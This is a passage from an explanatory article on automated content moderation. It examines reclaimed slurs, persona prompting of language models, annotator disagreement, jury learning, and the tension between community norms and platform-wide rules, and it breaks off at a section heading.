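They warn against generalising from personal traits. A model that receives an author's gender or race can end up labelling everything from one group as abusive or harmless, and the information may be missing or false. They consider patterns learned from a social network safer, but the evidence they cite only partly supports this. A model that used only the follower network also made faulty generalisations, and adding people's tweets improved it mainly by reducing false alarms. They also cite research on people whose language is untypical of their gender, which found that these people's contacts didn't explain the difference. A model that relies on the network judges people by their acquaintances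 instead of their gender, which is more specific but can be just as wrong about an individual.

The second consideration is bias in the data. Besides the problem of a few prolific authors, Mishra and colleagues point to datasets drawn from a narrow range of demographic groups, whose dialects and habits a model will then treat as the norm. Another is privacy, because a detailed profile can identify people and expose their beliefs. The researchers also ask developers to state a system's purpose in advance, and they prefer systems that classify comments to those that classify people. A platform that labels a person abusive may shut them out of every conversation, including one in which they are trying to make amends.

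The last consideration is whether outsiders can work out what a system has learned about a group (observability). Mishra and colleagues describe users who notice that the system readily flags one community's messages and then report harmless messages from that community because they disagree with them.

The worked example shows why this could succeed. Suppose the platform runs its model only on reported messages. Gay visitors to the mocking forum post three friendly replies for every abusive one, but the model gives each reply a 57% probability of being abusive, so each report leads to a removal. The regulars don't need access to the model to exploit this, as long as they notice that reports against these visitors work and that regulars rarely report one another's posts. If the platform also counts removals against the author, every successful report makes the next one more likely to succeed.

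Mishra and colleagues offer this as a scenario and don't measure how often it happens. The scenario also complicates their call for explanations. They suggest telling users which rule from a prepared list they broke and highlighting the offending words. Such an explanation wouldn't reveal that the system treats a community's messages as suspect, or tell the man who answered back that his words broke no rule and the decision was based on the forum's reputation.

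### Asking a model to judge as a member of the group

A developer can also tell a large language model whom to imitate when judging a message, with an instruction such as "You are a gay man", instead of telling it who wrote the message. Researchers call the imitated person a persona. This is appealing because members of a group often recognise friendly and hostile uses of a word better than outsiders do. Whether it works depends on how well the model imitates group members.

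In *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judge 1,200 machine-written statements about six groups. The model judged each statement as a member of the group, as a member of a majority group, and with no persona. The detailed personas included a biography that the system wrote using Wikipedia. The table gives F1 scores for three of the groups.

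| Statements about | No persona | Simple in-group persona | Simple out-group persona | Detailed in-group persona | Detailed out-group persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ people | 0.669 | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.781 | 0.727 |
| Muslims | 0.715 | 0.648 | 0.635 | 0.637 | 0.579 |
| Black people | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.755 | 0.809 | 0.857 |

Gajewska and colleagues correctly emphasise that in-group personas usually did better than out-group ones. But for all six groups, the model did better with no persona than with any simple one. Detailed in-group personas did better than no persona for four groups, though for two of those, Black and Mexican people, the white persona did better still. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the background reading rather than the shared identity.

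The biographies themselves can be stereotypes. When the system had to supply a Catholic to judge a statement that people born outside the US shouldn't be allowed to live there, it generated Mrs. Eleanor Ainsworth, a devout parishioner in a small rural town who worries about declining morals and wants stricter border controls. Plenty of Catholics are immigrants or support immigration, but the system generated one to suit the topic.

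Other results are mixed. In *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026) gave models a persona and compared their answers with labels from annotators of the same race and gender. Personas usually brought the answers closer to the labels, but not for Hispanic women. These annotators had labelled 65% of the posts they rated offensive, the highest share of any group, while personas made the models more inclined to call posts inoffensive. The benefit was also smaller for models trained to reason before answering. The best method was a small classifier that combined the answers to four prompts, including one with no persona.

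In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) asked three models to classify 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hateful. Personas improved most of the results for Mistral-Medium, worsened all of them for Qwen3-32B, and barely affected GPT-OSS-120B. With or without a persona, all three models exaggerated the severity of the posts. The most accurate personas, including the male, white and right-wing ones, also exaggerated least. These personas may have scored well because they made an oversensitive model more lenient, which wouldn't mean that such people judge hate speech better.

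Yang and colleagues could compare personas with real members of the same groups only on judging sentiment and answering common-sense questions, not on hate speech. Personas had little effect on accuracy in those two tasks, and some made two of the models clearly worse at matching the answers of older African Americans. For hate speech, the models' written reasoning sometimes followed a caricature of the group. Given the same post, the persona with higher education leaned towards "hate speech", the one without formal education chose "offensive", and the right-wing one chose "normal".

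Political personas show how an average can hide such effects. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had six models take a political questionnaire while imitating each of 200,000 invented people, then had the models moderate content using the most extreme personas. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on general hate speech was 78.0% without a persona and 78.3% on average with one. The team also gave the text models 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups and that annotators had labelled hateful. The table gives the share of these posts that a large and a small model detected.

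| Posts that attack | Large model, left persona | Large model, right persona | Small model, left persona | Small model, right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% | 66.4% | 47.9% |
| Communists | 68.8% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 43.0% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% | 56.6% | 42.5% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% | 51.2% | 40.6% |

The small model, Llama-3.1-8B, was stricter when given a left-wing persona, whoever the target was. The large model was stricter about attacks on its persona's own side. A third model, of intermediate size, behaved like the large one, but it came from a different developer, so size may not be the only cause. Civelli and colleagues deliberately chose extreme personas, and ordinary ones would probably produce smaller gaps. But an operator who checked only overall accuracy would have missed even these gaps.

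All of these models are older than the leading models of late 2026, but newer models can also apply uneven standards without being assigned a persona. For three of the four models that Wang and Song tested, 56% to 73% of the explanations for missed hateful statements about women described the statement as a personal matter or as not targeting women as a group. At most 7% of the explanations did so for the same sentences about other groups.

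### Why imitation flattens a group

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) offers an explanation for these failures. Language models learn mostly from online text that rarely states who wrote it. When a text does name a group, its author may well be an outsider. A model told to answer "as a gay man" could therefore draw on what other people say about gay men. Training also rewards a model for predicting the most likely next words, which favours the most common view in a group over the range of views its members hold.

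Wang and colleagues compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. People answered open questions as themselves, and outsiders answered by imitating or describing the group. On questions about life in America and politics, the models' answers for several groups resembled the outsiders' imitations more than the members' own answers. This pattern was most consistent for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. For example, when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

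The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. When the team sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three. Raising the model's "temperature", a setting that makes its word choice more random, turned the answers into gibberish before they became as varied as people's. Non-binary participants described a range of pronouns and experiences, while the models' answers repeatedly focused on the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored.

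Wang and colleagues found an exception when models judged whether a message was toxic. The models showed no tendency to resemble outsiders, because neither people's identities nor the models' personas changed the answers much. Wang and colleagues therefore consider personas less harmful for such tasks and possibly acceptable where human labelling would cost too much. That part of the study used only three messages and compared only racial groups, so it provides little evidence about reclaimed slurs, where group membership matters far more.

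Flattening is the more serious worry for the support forum. Some members enjoy being called the f-slur by friends and others hate it, and a model that answers as "a gay man" will tend to give one of these views as if they all held it. Personas based on traits other than identity can reduce this problem. When the goal was only to get a wide range of answers, Wang and colleagues got at least as much variety from personas built on hobbies, personality types or even star signs as from those built on race or gender.

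### Abusers who imitate membership

If a model is more lenient toward messages that show signs of community membership, people have a reason to fake those signs. Gajewska and colleagues warn that attackers could manipulate identity cues to get hateful content past a system, though they don't test this.

Suppose that in the mocking forum, 80% of the people who use the ambiguous sentence without malice have a pride flag in their profile, and only 10% of the abusers do. The flag has a likelihood ratio for abuse of 10/80, or 1/8. For authors with a flag, the odds of abuse fall from 4 to 0.5, so the model allows the sentence. It then allows 160 of the 200 acceptable sentences, but also 80 of the 800 abusive ones.

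Now suppose the abusers notice, and 40% of them display a flag. The likelihood ratio rises to 40/80 and the odds of abuse become 2, so an updated model marks everyone's sentences as abusive again, including those of the 160 people whose flags are sincere. With such a model, the flag stops protecting anyone once more than 20% of the abusers display it. A model that hasn't been updated lets through 320 abusive sentences instead of 80.

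Some signs, such as years of friendly posts and friendly replies, are much harder to fake than an emoji. But they favour established members over newcomers, people who have only just come out, and people who keep their sexuality to themselves. When a man posts in the support forum for the first time, his message may be the only evidence available.

An abuser can benefit from a community's reputation without a profile, just by joining the support forum. The model then flags a message only if its text is more than four times as likely to be abusive. Real membership doesn't settle what a message means either, since gay men can use the f-slur to hurt each other. A system that treats membership as permission will miss that abuse.

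## Whose norms does the model learn?

A model can learn a forum's norms only from some record of them, such as votes, removals, written rules or labels. The people who make these records are rarely a fair sample of the members. Even when they are, the usual ways of combining their judgments leave the model with the majority's view. In the support forum, the majority could be the men who enjoy being called the f-slur, even though other members hate it.

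### Votes, removals, rules and labels

| Record | Whose judgment it contains | Whose judgment it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes and downvotes | People who vote, including passing visitors | Members who read without voting, and anyone the voters outnumber |
| Removals | The moderators on duty and the people who report messages | Members who would have kept the message, or who objected to one that stayed up |
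| Written rules | Whoever ran the forum when the rules were written | Members who joined later or had no say |
| Annotators' labels | Usually paid workers from outside the forum | Most or all of the members |

The VASTU benchmark used upvotes to define what a forum values. Upvotes have the advantage of involving many people, but Gilbert (2023), in *Towards Intersectional Moderation*, cites research showing that voting can also promote dominant views and silence marginalised people. She studied AskHistorians, a Reddit forum for questions about history, whose founder preferred to moderate very little. As the forum grew, Holocaust denial and denial of the genocide of American Indians began to attract upvotes, and the moderators became much stricter. A model trained on those upvotes could have learned that denial was welcome.

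Removals can depend on a single moderator. Gilbert joined the AskHistorians moderators for more than a year and describes a dispute over an answer about the history of education. An influential moderator, whom she calls Becca, said the answer was wrong and asked for its removal. Several others didn't understand the objection but deferred to her expertise, and one later said that some of them may have been too tired to argue. The team removed the answer and then a similar one by another expert, but restored both some hours later. Becca reopened the argument the next day. A training set collected while both answers were down would label them as violations, even though most of the team did not believe they were.

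Someone has to have the authority to write and interpret a community's rules, even if written rules look more impersonal. Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) note in *Like trainer, like bot* that moderators may appoint themselves, as on Reddit, be chosen partly democratically, as on Wikipedia, or earn their powers through reputation, as on Stack Exchange. The community's rules may therefore be one founder's or the result of a long public argument, and a model that reads only the text can't distinguish the two.

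### How a majority vote erases 30% of members

Annotation seems fairer than any of these, because a developer can choose the annotators at random. But suppose someone in the support forum makes a joke that 30% of the members find insulting and 70% do not. The developer picks five members at random and uses the majority's answer as the label. The joke gets the label "insulting" only if at least three of the five object:

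P = 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163

The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five annotators object. The joke is therefore labelled insulting about 16% of the time, although 30% of members find it insulting. Hiring more annotators widens the gap. With eleven, the joke is labelled insulting about 8% of the time.

Of 100 training jokes of this kind, about 16 are labelled insulting and 84 acceptable, and nothing in their wording separates the two groups. A model that outputs the more likely label will never label such a joke insulting. Its measured accuracy will still look respectable, because its output will match 84% of the labels in a test set made the same way.

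Training on all the individual votes instead of the majority's label doesn't solve the problem. With 30% of the votes for "insulting" and 70% for "acceptable", the more likely label is still "acceptable". Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that, in general, a model reduces its average error most by predicting the opinions of the largest group. They also cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when researchers took account of labels from outside the majority.

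A model could output a score, such as 0.3, and leave the decision to the forum, which is better than discarding the minority's view. But the score doesn't show who objects. A score of 0.3 could mean that a joke irritates members scattered across the forum, or that it insults nearly every trans member and hardly anyone else. A moderator might reasonably treat those two jokes differently.

### Do models inherit their annotators' norms?

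Binns and colleagues tested how much the choice of annotators matters, using 100,000 Wikipedia discussion-page comments that crowdworkers had rated for toxicity. About 56% of the workers were men and 29% were women; the rest gave another answer or none. The team trained ten simple classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix, then tested each one against men's and women's ratings of new comments.

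| Classifiers trained on | Toxic comments caught, by men's ratings | Toxic comments caught, by women's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men's ratings | 46% | 42% |
| Women's ratings | 47% | 43% |

Switching between men's and women's ratings made a difference of one percentage point when training the classifier and four when testing it. Even classifiers trained on women's ratings matched men's judgments better than women's, possibly because the women agreed with each other slightly less, which makes their average rating harder to predict.

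According to Binns and colleagues' figures, both kinds of classifier missed more of the comments that women found toxic than of those that men found toxic, and did about equally well on the comments each group found acceptable. This doesn't match the paper's conclusion that the classifiers were more likely to flag comments that women found acceptable. The experiment is good evidence that a classifier can work less well for one group of readers than another, but weak evidence that it learns the norms of the people who labelled its training data. The team chose gender mainly because it gave them large, balanced samples, and didn't intend to draw general conclusions about it. Effects could be larger for groups that disagree more sharply, such as people who use a reclaimed slur and people who hate it.

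Their broader argument, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is that no classifier can be neutral between people who disagree about what is acceptable. Even in a forum where everyone agrees today, a model trained on past decisions will enforce those decisions on future members, who may want different norms.

### When outvoted members leave

A model can also change the community it learns from. Suppose the support forum has 1,000 members, and the 300 who dislike the joke keep seeing it. Some complain, and the model removes their complaints. The forum-specific models that Kim and colleagues tested made a similar mistake, flagging neutral comments for containing the word "mod". If a fifth of the remaining objectors leave before each retraining and nobody else does, 240 of 940 members object after one round and 192 of 892 after two. Without anyone changing their mind, the objectors' share has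 fallen from 30% to 21.5%, and the chance that most of a random group of five members label the joke insulting has fallen from 16% to 7%.

The departures make the next model look more accurate, because fewer people are left to disagree with it. They also make the forum look more united than it was.

Binns and colleagues warn that automated moderation could amplify a community's existing norms and conflicts. This feedback loop is plausible, but they did not measure it. They trained their classifiers on a fixed set of comments and followed no community over time. Gilbert cites research suggesting that even a temporary ban may discourage people from contributing later, which is some evidence for one part of the loop. To measure the whole loop, researchers would have to follow a forum's members through several rounds of retraining and distinguish those who left because of the model from those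 who would have left anyway. The size of the effect could vary a lot. On Reddit, unhappy members can start a forum of their own, where they are the majority, but a small group in a small town's only chat server may have nowhere else to go.

### Members of the same group disagree too

An obvious remedy is to ask the people a word targets. Chance and colleagues tested whether that produces reliable labels. They recruited members of three groups through the researcher networks Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning. Of 54 people who responded, 21 completed the task. Each labelled 100 of the posts that Chance and Chang later used, all containing a slur for the annotator's own group. The annotators recorded whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, whom it was aimed at and how the author was using it. They also answered the two questions about whether to report a post written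 by an insider or by an outsider.

The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, unlike the usual form of Cohen's kappa, can handle more than two annotators and missing answers:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement among annotators, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. If annotators disagree in 40% of comparisons and chance would produce 50%, alpha is 0.2. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers usually consider 0.8 high.

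| Question | F-slur | N-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions together | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Report it if an insider wrote it? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it if an outsider wrote it? | 0.24 | -0.06 | 0.25 |

Agreement was low on every question, though somewhat higher on whether a use was derogatory. Annotators found it especially hard to say what kind of reclamation a text contained. Some couldn't imagine a friendly use of the slur in the text. Even when the team combined all kinds of reclamation into one label, all the annotators agreed on only 11% to 13% of the texts.

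The team then interviewed seven of the annotators. One, who is trans, did not reclaim the f-slur and saw it as a word that mainly cisgender (non-trans) gay men had reclaimed, which made it an outsider's word to this annotator. The same person wondered how far a moderator could trust one reader's report of harm, since removing a post might harm the people who use the word among themselves. Others had grown up with different slurs in different languages. Both people interviewed about the n-word thought only Black people should use it.

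That last point fits poorly with the table, where agreement about outsiders' use of the n-word is below chance. The way alpha corrects for chance may explain this. If annotators want nearly every such text reported, two randomly chosen answers will usually match (about 90% of the time at a reporting rate of 95%), so agreement adds little to alpha and a few exceptions can push it below 0. Most of the annotators may therefore share a norm despite the low figure.

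Some of the disagreement also came from missing information. Two people labelled a joke about wanting "a lemonade moment" differently because one thought it referred to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Several texts with the f-slur used it in the British sense of a cigarette. People who understand a message differently may still share norms, and might agree if they could see the conversation.

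Chance and colleagues conclude that membership of a group isn't enough to produce a reliable set of labels. The study supports that conclusion for the people who took part, but 21 annotators are far too few to estimate how divided Black people, LGBTQ people or women are. The researchers say they were not looking for a representative sample. Most participants probably had unusual expertise because they were recruited through research networks, and not all of them spoke English as a first language. The team chose texts that an automated classifier rated either very toxic or not toxic, so the mix isn't typical of everyday posts. The study also had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show whether insiders disagree more or less than other people do.

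### Choosing a jury

If people disagree both within a random sample and within the targeted group, someone has to decide whose judgment counts. Jury learning makes that decision explicit. Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment, much as a film service predicts each customer's ratings. The model represents the comment, the annotator and the annotator's social groups, such as those based on race, gender and politics, as rows of numbers and combines them.

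An operator then specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example six women and six men, with a certain number of Black jurors. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a comment from 0 to 4, and averages the predictions. It does this 100 times and takes the median. The comment counts as toxic if the median is at least 1 ("slightly toxic").

Jury learning's predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that does not account for who the annotator is. A version given only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81. Group membership alone therefore produced less than a third of the improvement, and most of the rest came from learning about individuals. Learning about individuals is an advantage over the personas in the previous section, which give a whole group one imagined voice. The standard model was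 also much less accurate for some groups than others, with an average error of 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.87 for white ones. With jury learning, the errors were 0.65 and 0.60.

Eighteen volunteer moderators, mostly from Discord, then designed juries for an imaginary platform, and the team could analyse sixteen of the juries. The existing dataset's annotators, treated as a jury, were 74% white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Using these juries changed about 14% of the decisions, with the changes concentrated among the comments that annotators disagreed on most.

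The experiment shows that the jury's composition affects its decisions, but not that the new decisions were better, because no community put them into practice. The method also gives a minority power only if the operator chooses to. A jury with the same makeup as the support forum will often decide as the forum's majority would.

Averaging the ratings lets a strongly offended minority of jurors prevail, which a majority vote would never allow. Suppose four of the twelve jurors find the joke insulting and the other eight rate it 0. If the four each give it a 4, the average is 1.33 and the joke counts as toxic, but if they each give it a 2, the average is 0.67 and it doesn't. In the same way, a third of jurors who strongly object to harmless messages about gay people could get those messages counted as toxic.

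Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could choose racist jurors and get a racist model. A platform could also use its jury to avoid blame for its decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition, and their system can calculate the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision. With that information, a community member could at least see that a joke stayed up because the jury contained, say, one trans person instead of three.

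### Does it help to train on the targeted group's labels?

A simpler approach is to train the model only on labels from the group that a message is about. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women, Asian people and LGBTQ people. The posts came from a collection of machine-written statements, and many had an invented conversation around them. Three members of the group that a post was about and three non-members rated each post.

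Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. In most of these cases, outsiders saw harm where insiders saw none, particularly in posts about women, LGBTQ people and Jewish people. With posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that insiders recognised. A model that learns from outsiders can therefore be too strict with posts about one group and too lenient with posts about another. Adding conversational context reduced the disagreement for posts about Black and Asian people but increased it for the other groups, so missing context explains only part of the disagreement.

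The team trained the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on three sets of labels and compared its answers with those of insiders.

| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' | 72.3% |
| Majority of insiders and outsiders | 74.9% |
| Insiders' | 75.2% |

Suvarna and colleagues argue that insiders' labels should be the standard for detecting toxicity, and that mixing in outsiders' labels dilutes them. But the last two rows differ by only 0.3 percentage points, or about two of the 669 test posts. The test also favoured insiders' labels, because insiders supplied the correct answers. Using only outsiders' labels hurt performance more clearly, by the equivalent of about 19 posts. The result is a good reason to include insiders' labels, but almost no reason to exclude outsiders' labels.

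Combining three insiders' ratings also erases disagreement among them. If 30% of gay men find a joke insulting, a model trained on gay men's combined labels will usually miss it, for the same reason as before. Suvarna and colleagues acknowledge that a combined score can't capture the range of views within a group.

### When do annotators' demographics help?

Another approach keeps the disagreement and uses annotators' demographics to predict it. Results have been inconsistent, and Cai and Zafarani (2026) tried to find out why in *When Does Demographic Information Help*. They split a large hate speech dataset into training and test comments in 1,400 ways. For each split, they compared a model that was given only the comment with one that was also given facts about the annotator, such as race or gender.

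Demographic information helped most when annotators mostly agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments. It also helped more when there was more training data and when the test set contained combinations of traits that the model had already seen. Agreement in training seems to give the model a clear pattern to learn, and disagreement in the test leaves differences that demographics can explain. When the researchers removed the middle label, "unclear", the link between disagreement in the test and the benefit almost disappeared.

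A divided forum may have trouble meeting these conditions. Its past and future messages come from the same members, and if those members disagree about one set, they will probably disagree about the other. The findings are also correlations, and Cai and Zafarani don't claim that each condition causes the benefit.

They used the pattern to design a model that consults demographics only when the text leaves it uncertain:

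z = z_text + g × r, where g = σ((u − τ) / T)

Here z_text contains the text-only model's scores for each label, and r is a correction based on the comment and the annotator's demographics. The uncertainty u runs from 0 to 1. The gate g is half open when u equals τ, and T controls how sharply it opens. If the model is confident that a comment is hateful, the annotator's background has little effect on the prediction.

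With one base model, this raised AUROC (out of 100) from 87.07 to 87.39 on the large dataset and from 71.55 to 75.71 on a smaller one built to include many disputed comments. The correction helped with disputed comments but sometimes hurt performance on unanimous ones. Shuffling the demographics among annotators removed much of the benefit, so the model had learned a real relationship between annotators' demographics and the labels they give.

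The larger gain may be partly an artefact, though. In the smaller dataset, the same 262 people labelled both training and test comments, so an unusual combination of traits could help the model recognise an individual instead of learning about a group. Giving older language models information about the annotator, without any training, lowered AUROC in five of six comparisons.

Even a perfect version would only predict whether a particular reader would object to a joke. The support forum's moderators could learn from it that trans members are likely to find the joke insulting while most gay men are not, but they would still have to decide whether to remove the joke.

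### Explanations instead of votes

A minority that can't win a vote may still be able to explain its objection. In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried this in Bangladesh with Hindus, the largest religious minority, and the Chakma, the largest Indigenous one. Over about a month, 22 people from the two communities shared posts they found insensitive but the majority tended to dismiss, and explained their objections. This produced 132 examples with explanations.

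Mod-Guide gives these explanations to GPT-4, now an old model, through retrieval-augmented generation. When someone submits a message, software searches the collection for similar material and adds what it finds to the prompt. Contributors can add or correct explanations without retraining the model. An example doesn't need majority support to get into the collection.

One message told people who wanted the army to leave the hills, where many Chakma live, that they didn't even know how little they knew. Without the collection, GPT-4 classified the message as neither hurtful nor insensitive. With it, GPT-4 described the message as possibly dismissive and suggested an invitation to discuss the issue. A Chakma expert on Indigenous rights considered the second answer more accurate. In another case, GPT-4 flagged an offensive term for ethnic minorities but missed a vulgar insult aimed at Indigenous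 women, both with and without the collection.

The evaluation leaves the main question open. Das and colleagues tested the system on examples from the same collection it could search, so it may have found the message it was judging and its explanation. A fair test would use new messages. Retrieval clearly changed the wording of the answers, but only two experts compared their accuracy, on ten posts. A separate study asked 15 people which feedback they found most useful, but it compared five moderator roles, such as teacher and judge, rather than answers with and without the communities' explanations.

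One group's views can also dominate a collection of explanations. The Hindu expert said that some schools of Hinduism reject the use of idols in worship, while others consider it a way of connecting with God. Das and colleagues recruited many Hindus from underprivileged castes partly so that dominant castes would not define the religion for everyone. In the support forum, a collection written by the most active members could easily omit the objections of trans members, and the model would have no way to detect the omission.

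### Is civility a majority norm?

All these methods ask people to judge whether a message is toxic, insulting or insensitive, and some critics object to that standard. Oh (2025) argues in *From civility to parity* that automated moderation presents white, middle-class ideas of civility as neutral and penalises marginalised people for angry or disruptive speech. On this view, a migrant who swears at a politician for wanting to expel migrants is doing something different from a supporter of that politician who swears at migrants. Oh wants moderation to aim at equal participation in public debate instead of politeness.

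*Does Algorithmic Content Moderation Promote Democratic Discourse?* (Oh and Downey, 2024) distinguishes incivility, which concerns tone, from intolerance. Suppose a trans member of the support forum writes a furious, profane post telling the regulars to stop using the f-slur for her. One of them politely replies that people like her are confused and would be happier elsewhere. A model trained to detect incivility would probably flag her post and leave the reply alone, although only the reply tries to exclude someone.

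The targets of abuse also need civility rules, which is the objection to abandoning them. Gilbert notes that unrestrained bigotry can crowd marginalised people out of a discussion, and the early history of AskHistorians shows that good intentions offer little protection when nobody enforces a rule. Even Golunova (2025), who criticises algorithmic moderation from a feminist perspective in *A Misogynistic Glitch?*, calls moderation crucial for countering abuse. One of Chance and colleagues' interviewees described organising local networks to report abusive accounts together, which works only if the platform enforces rules against abuse.

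The same people can object both to harassment and to excessive moderation of their own posts. Marshall (2021) argues in *Algorithmic Misogynoir in Content Moderation Practice* that Black people and women are more likely to face online harassment, and that Black women's posts also get more scrutiny than those of white women. Loosening the rules for everyone might spare some of their posts but would also expose them to more harassment.

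A forum can avoid part of this conflict by writing separate rules for tone and for attacks on people, which could allow swearing by itself but prohibit telling a member to leave because she is trans. Separate rules don't settle how to treat a furious post that also insults a member. It is also unclear who should get extra latitude. Gay men are a minority in most places but the majority in the support forum, where a rule that favours "marginalised voices" could protect either the regulars who use the slur or the trans woman who asks them to stop.

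## Should local norms ever excuse what a platform forbids?

A model that respects local norms will tolerate abuse in communities where abuse is normal. Suppose the forum that mocks gay people has a written rule that members may call gay men whatever they like, and its moderators have never removed an insult. A model that follows the forum's rules or learned from its past removals will leave the jeer about the meet-up alone.

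This is compatible with the earlier evidence that a forum's name makes a model stricter in hostile forums, because different people set the standard in each case. Kurrek and colleagues' annotators judged comments from every forum by the same definition of derogatory use, so the name only helped the model work out what a comment meant. Kim and colleagues trained models on each forum's removals, so those models learned what the forum's own moderators considered acceptable. The objection applies only when community context changes the rule a model applies, not when it helps the model interpret a message.

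### One standard, a floor, or self-government

The best argument for holding everyone to one standard is that outsiders often bear the harm. The men in the photograph never joined the mocking forum and had no say in its rules, so its members can't consent to the jeer on their behalf. A single standard also tells people in advance what they may post. *Reconsidering Community Self-Moderation* (Seering, 2020) discusses David Kaye's proposal to make human rights law that standard, with more local involvement in decisions. Seering objects that this would require an enormous system of global governance, in which people with money and legal expertise would have the most influence.

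A second position is that communities should set their own norms within platform-wide rules, as they do on Reddit. One forum can welcome medical advice and another can ban it, but neither can permit attacks on gay people. Most of what a forum decides affects only people who chose to take part, and they usually know best what their own talk means, so the platform needs to step in only when the harm is serious or reaches other people.

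The minimum rules for every community are usually written by a company far from most of its users. Participants in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that global rules mostly reflect Western views, and one pointed out that millions of people are too many to be a single community with shared values. In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) asked Arab annotators, ten per post, to judge 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted. The study found a clear gap between how the annotators understood Facebook's rules and how Facebook enforced them. Some of that gap could come from enforcement errors rather than different values.

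The third position is full self-government. Seering argues that large platforms can't realistically examine every post closely enough to understand its local context, and wants communities to play a larger part in moderation. A supporter of full self-government would go further and deny the platform any power to overrule communities, because a company that can close the mocking forum can also close the support forum, for instance if its owners change or a hostile government pressures it.

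CommuniTree, an online bulletin board that opened near San Francisco in 1978, shows one danger of letting communities govern themselves. Its software stopped operators from screening messages and made deletion difficult. When schools acquired Apple computers a few years later, teenagers filled the board with obscenities, and it collapsed within months. This is better evidence that self-government needs moderation tools than that it can't work, though such tools don't help when the moderators are the ones abusing members.

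### A jeer, a friendly insult and a photograph

The three positions give different answers in three cases. The photograph comes from a study in Bangladesh and shows village children swimming without clothes.

| Position | Jeer in the mocking forum | Friendly insult among players | Photograph of the children |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard | Comes down | Depends on whether the rule covers welcome insults | Comes down |
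| Local norms above a floor | Comes down if the floor covers attacks on gay people | Stays up if the forum allows it | Comes down if the floor covers child nudity |
| Full self-government | Stays up | Stays up if the forum allows it | Stays up if the community allows it |

The jeer is the clearest case against full self-government, because the people it harms have no voice in the forum.

Friendly insults are the clearest case for local norms. If two players on a forum enjoy insulting each other, removing their messages protects nobody. A platform-wide rule can also allow these messages if it forbids unwelcome insults instead of rude words, but the model then needs evidence that the insult was welcome, such as the players' earlier exchanges. That evidence can mislead, because a new player may laugh along for fear of losing a place on the team. A complaint from the target should outweigh the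 forum's usual tolerance. That tolerance is also a weaker excuse when players use the f-slur as casual praise, since gay players who read it never agreed to its use.

### Posts from Bangladesh under Facebook's rules

For *Decolonizing Content Moderation*, Shahid and Vashistha (2023) interviewed 19 Bangladeshi users whom Facebook had restricted for breaking its rules. They recruited participants through Bangladeshi Facebook groups and personal contacts, spoke to them in Bengali for about 50 minutes each, and collected 38 screenshots of their violation records.

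One participant photographed the children in his village, where they usually swim naked. Facebook removed the pictures as child nudity. Another helped moderate a group of 90,000 people that provided support in health emergencies. Members who needed blood donors posted phone numbers and hospital addresses. Facebook treated these posts as breaches of privacy and deleted the whole group. A third participant called a friend a "fat pig" after the friend complained about failing to attract girls. Facebook removed the comment as bullying and restricted the participant for three days, although he said his friend was fine with it.

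Shahid and Vashistha see these decisions as a powerful company imposing Western norms on everyone else. The blood donation group best supports their view, because a privacy rule exists to protect people from unwanted exposure, and these members had shared their contact details so that donors could reach them.

The photographs are a harder case. Local custom shows that the photographer meant no harm, but a rule against child nudity also protects children from strangers anywhere who might copy the pictures. The children can't consent to that risk, and neither the photographer nor the village can remove it. Knowing the local custom is a better reason to explain the removal and not penalize the photographer than to leave the pictures up.

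Some of the other removals had little to do with culture. When a student asked who wanted to burn effigies of the semester, a friend replied "Will burn tomorrow", and Facebook removed the reply for inciting violence. A model that classified the reply without the question before it could have made the same mistake with a student in Ohio.

The participants did not simply want fewer rules. A secular activist said that Facebook left up posts in which Islamic militants threatened to murder people like him. Another participant described a group for Bangladeshis in Canada whose administrators belittled a Hindu for commenting on Muslim marriage, then expelled him. If groups governed themselves entirely, he would have no way to appeal. These people disagree about what Bangladeshi norms are, so a platform can't defer to "local norms" without choosing whose norms to follow.

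The study can't show how often such mistakes happen. All 19 participants had university degrees, 18 were men, and Shahid and Vashistha recruited only people whom Facebook had penalised. Facebook often gave no reason for a removal, so the participants had to guess why.

### Reading context under a single standard

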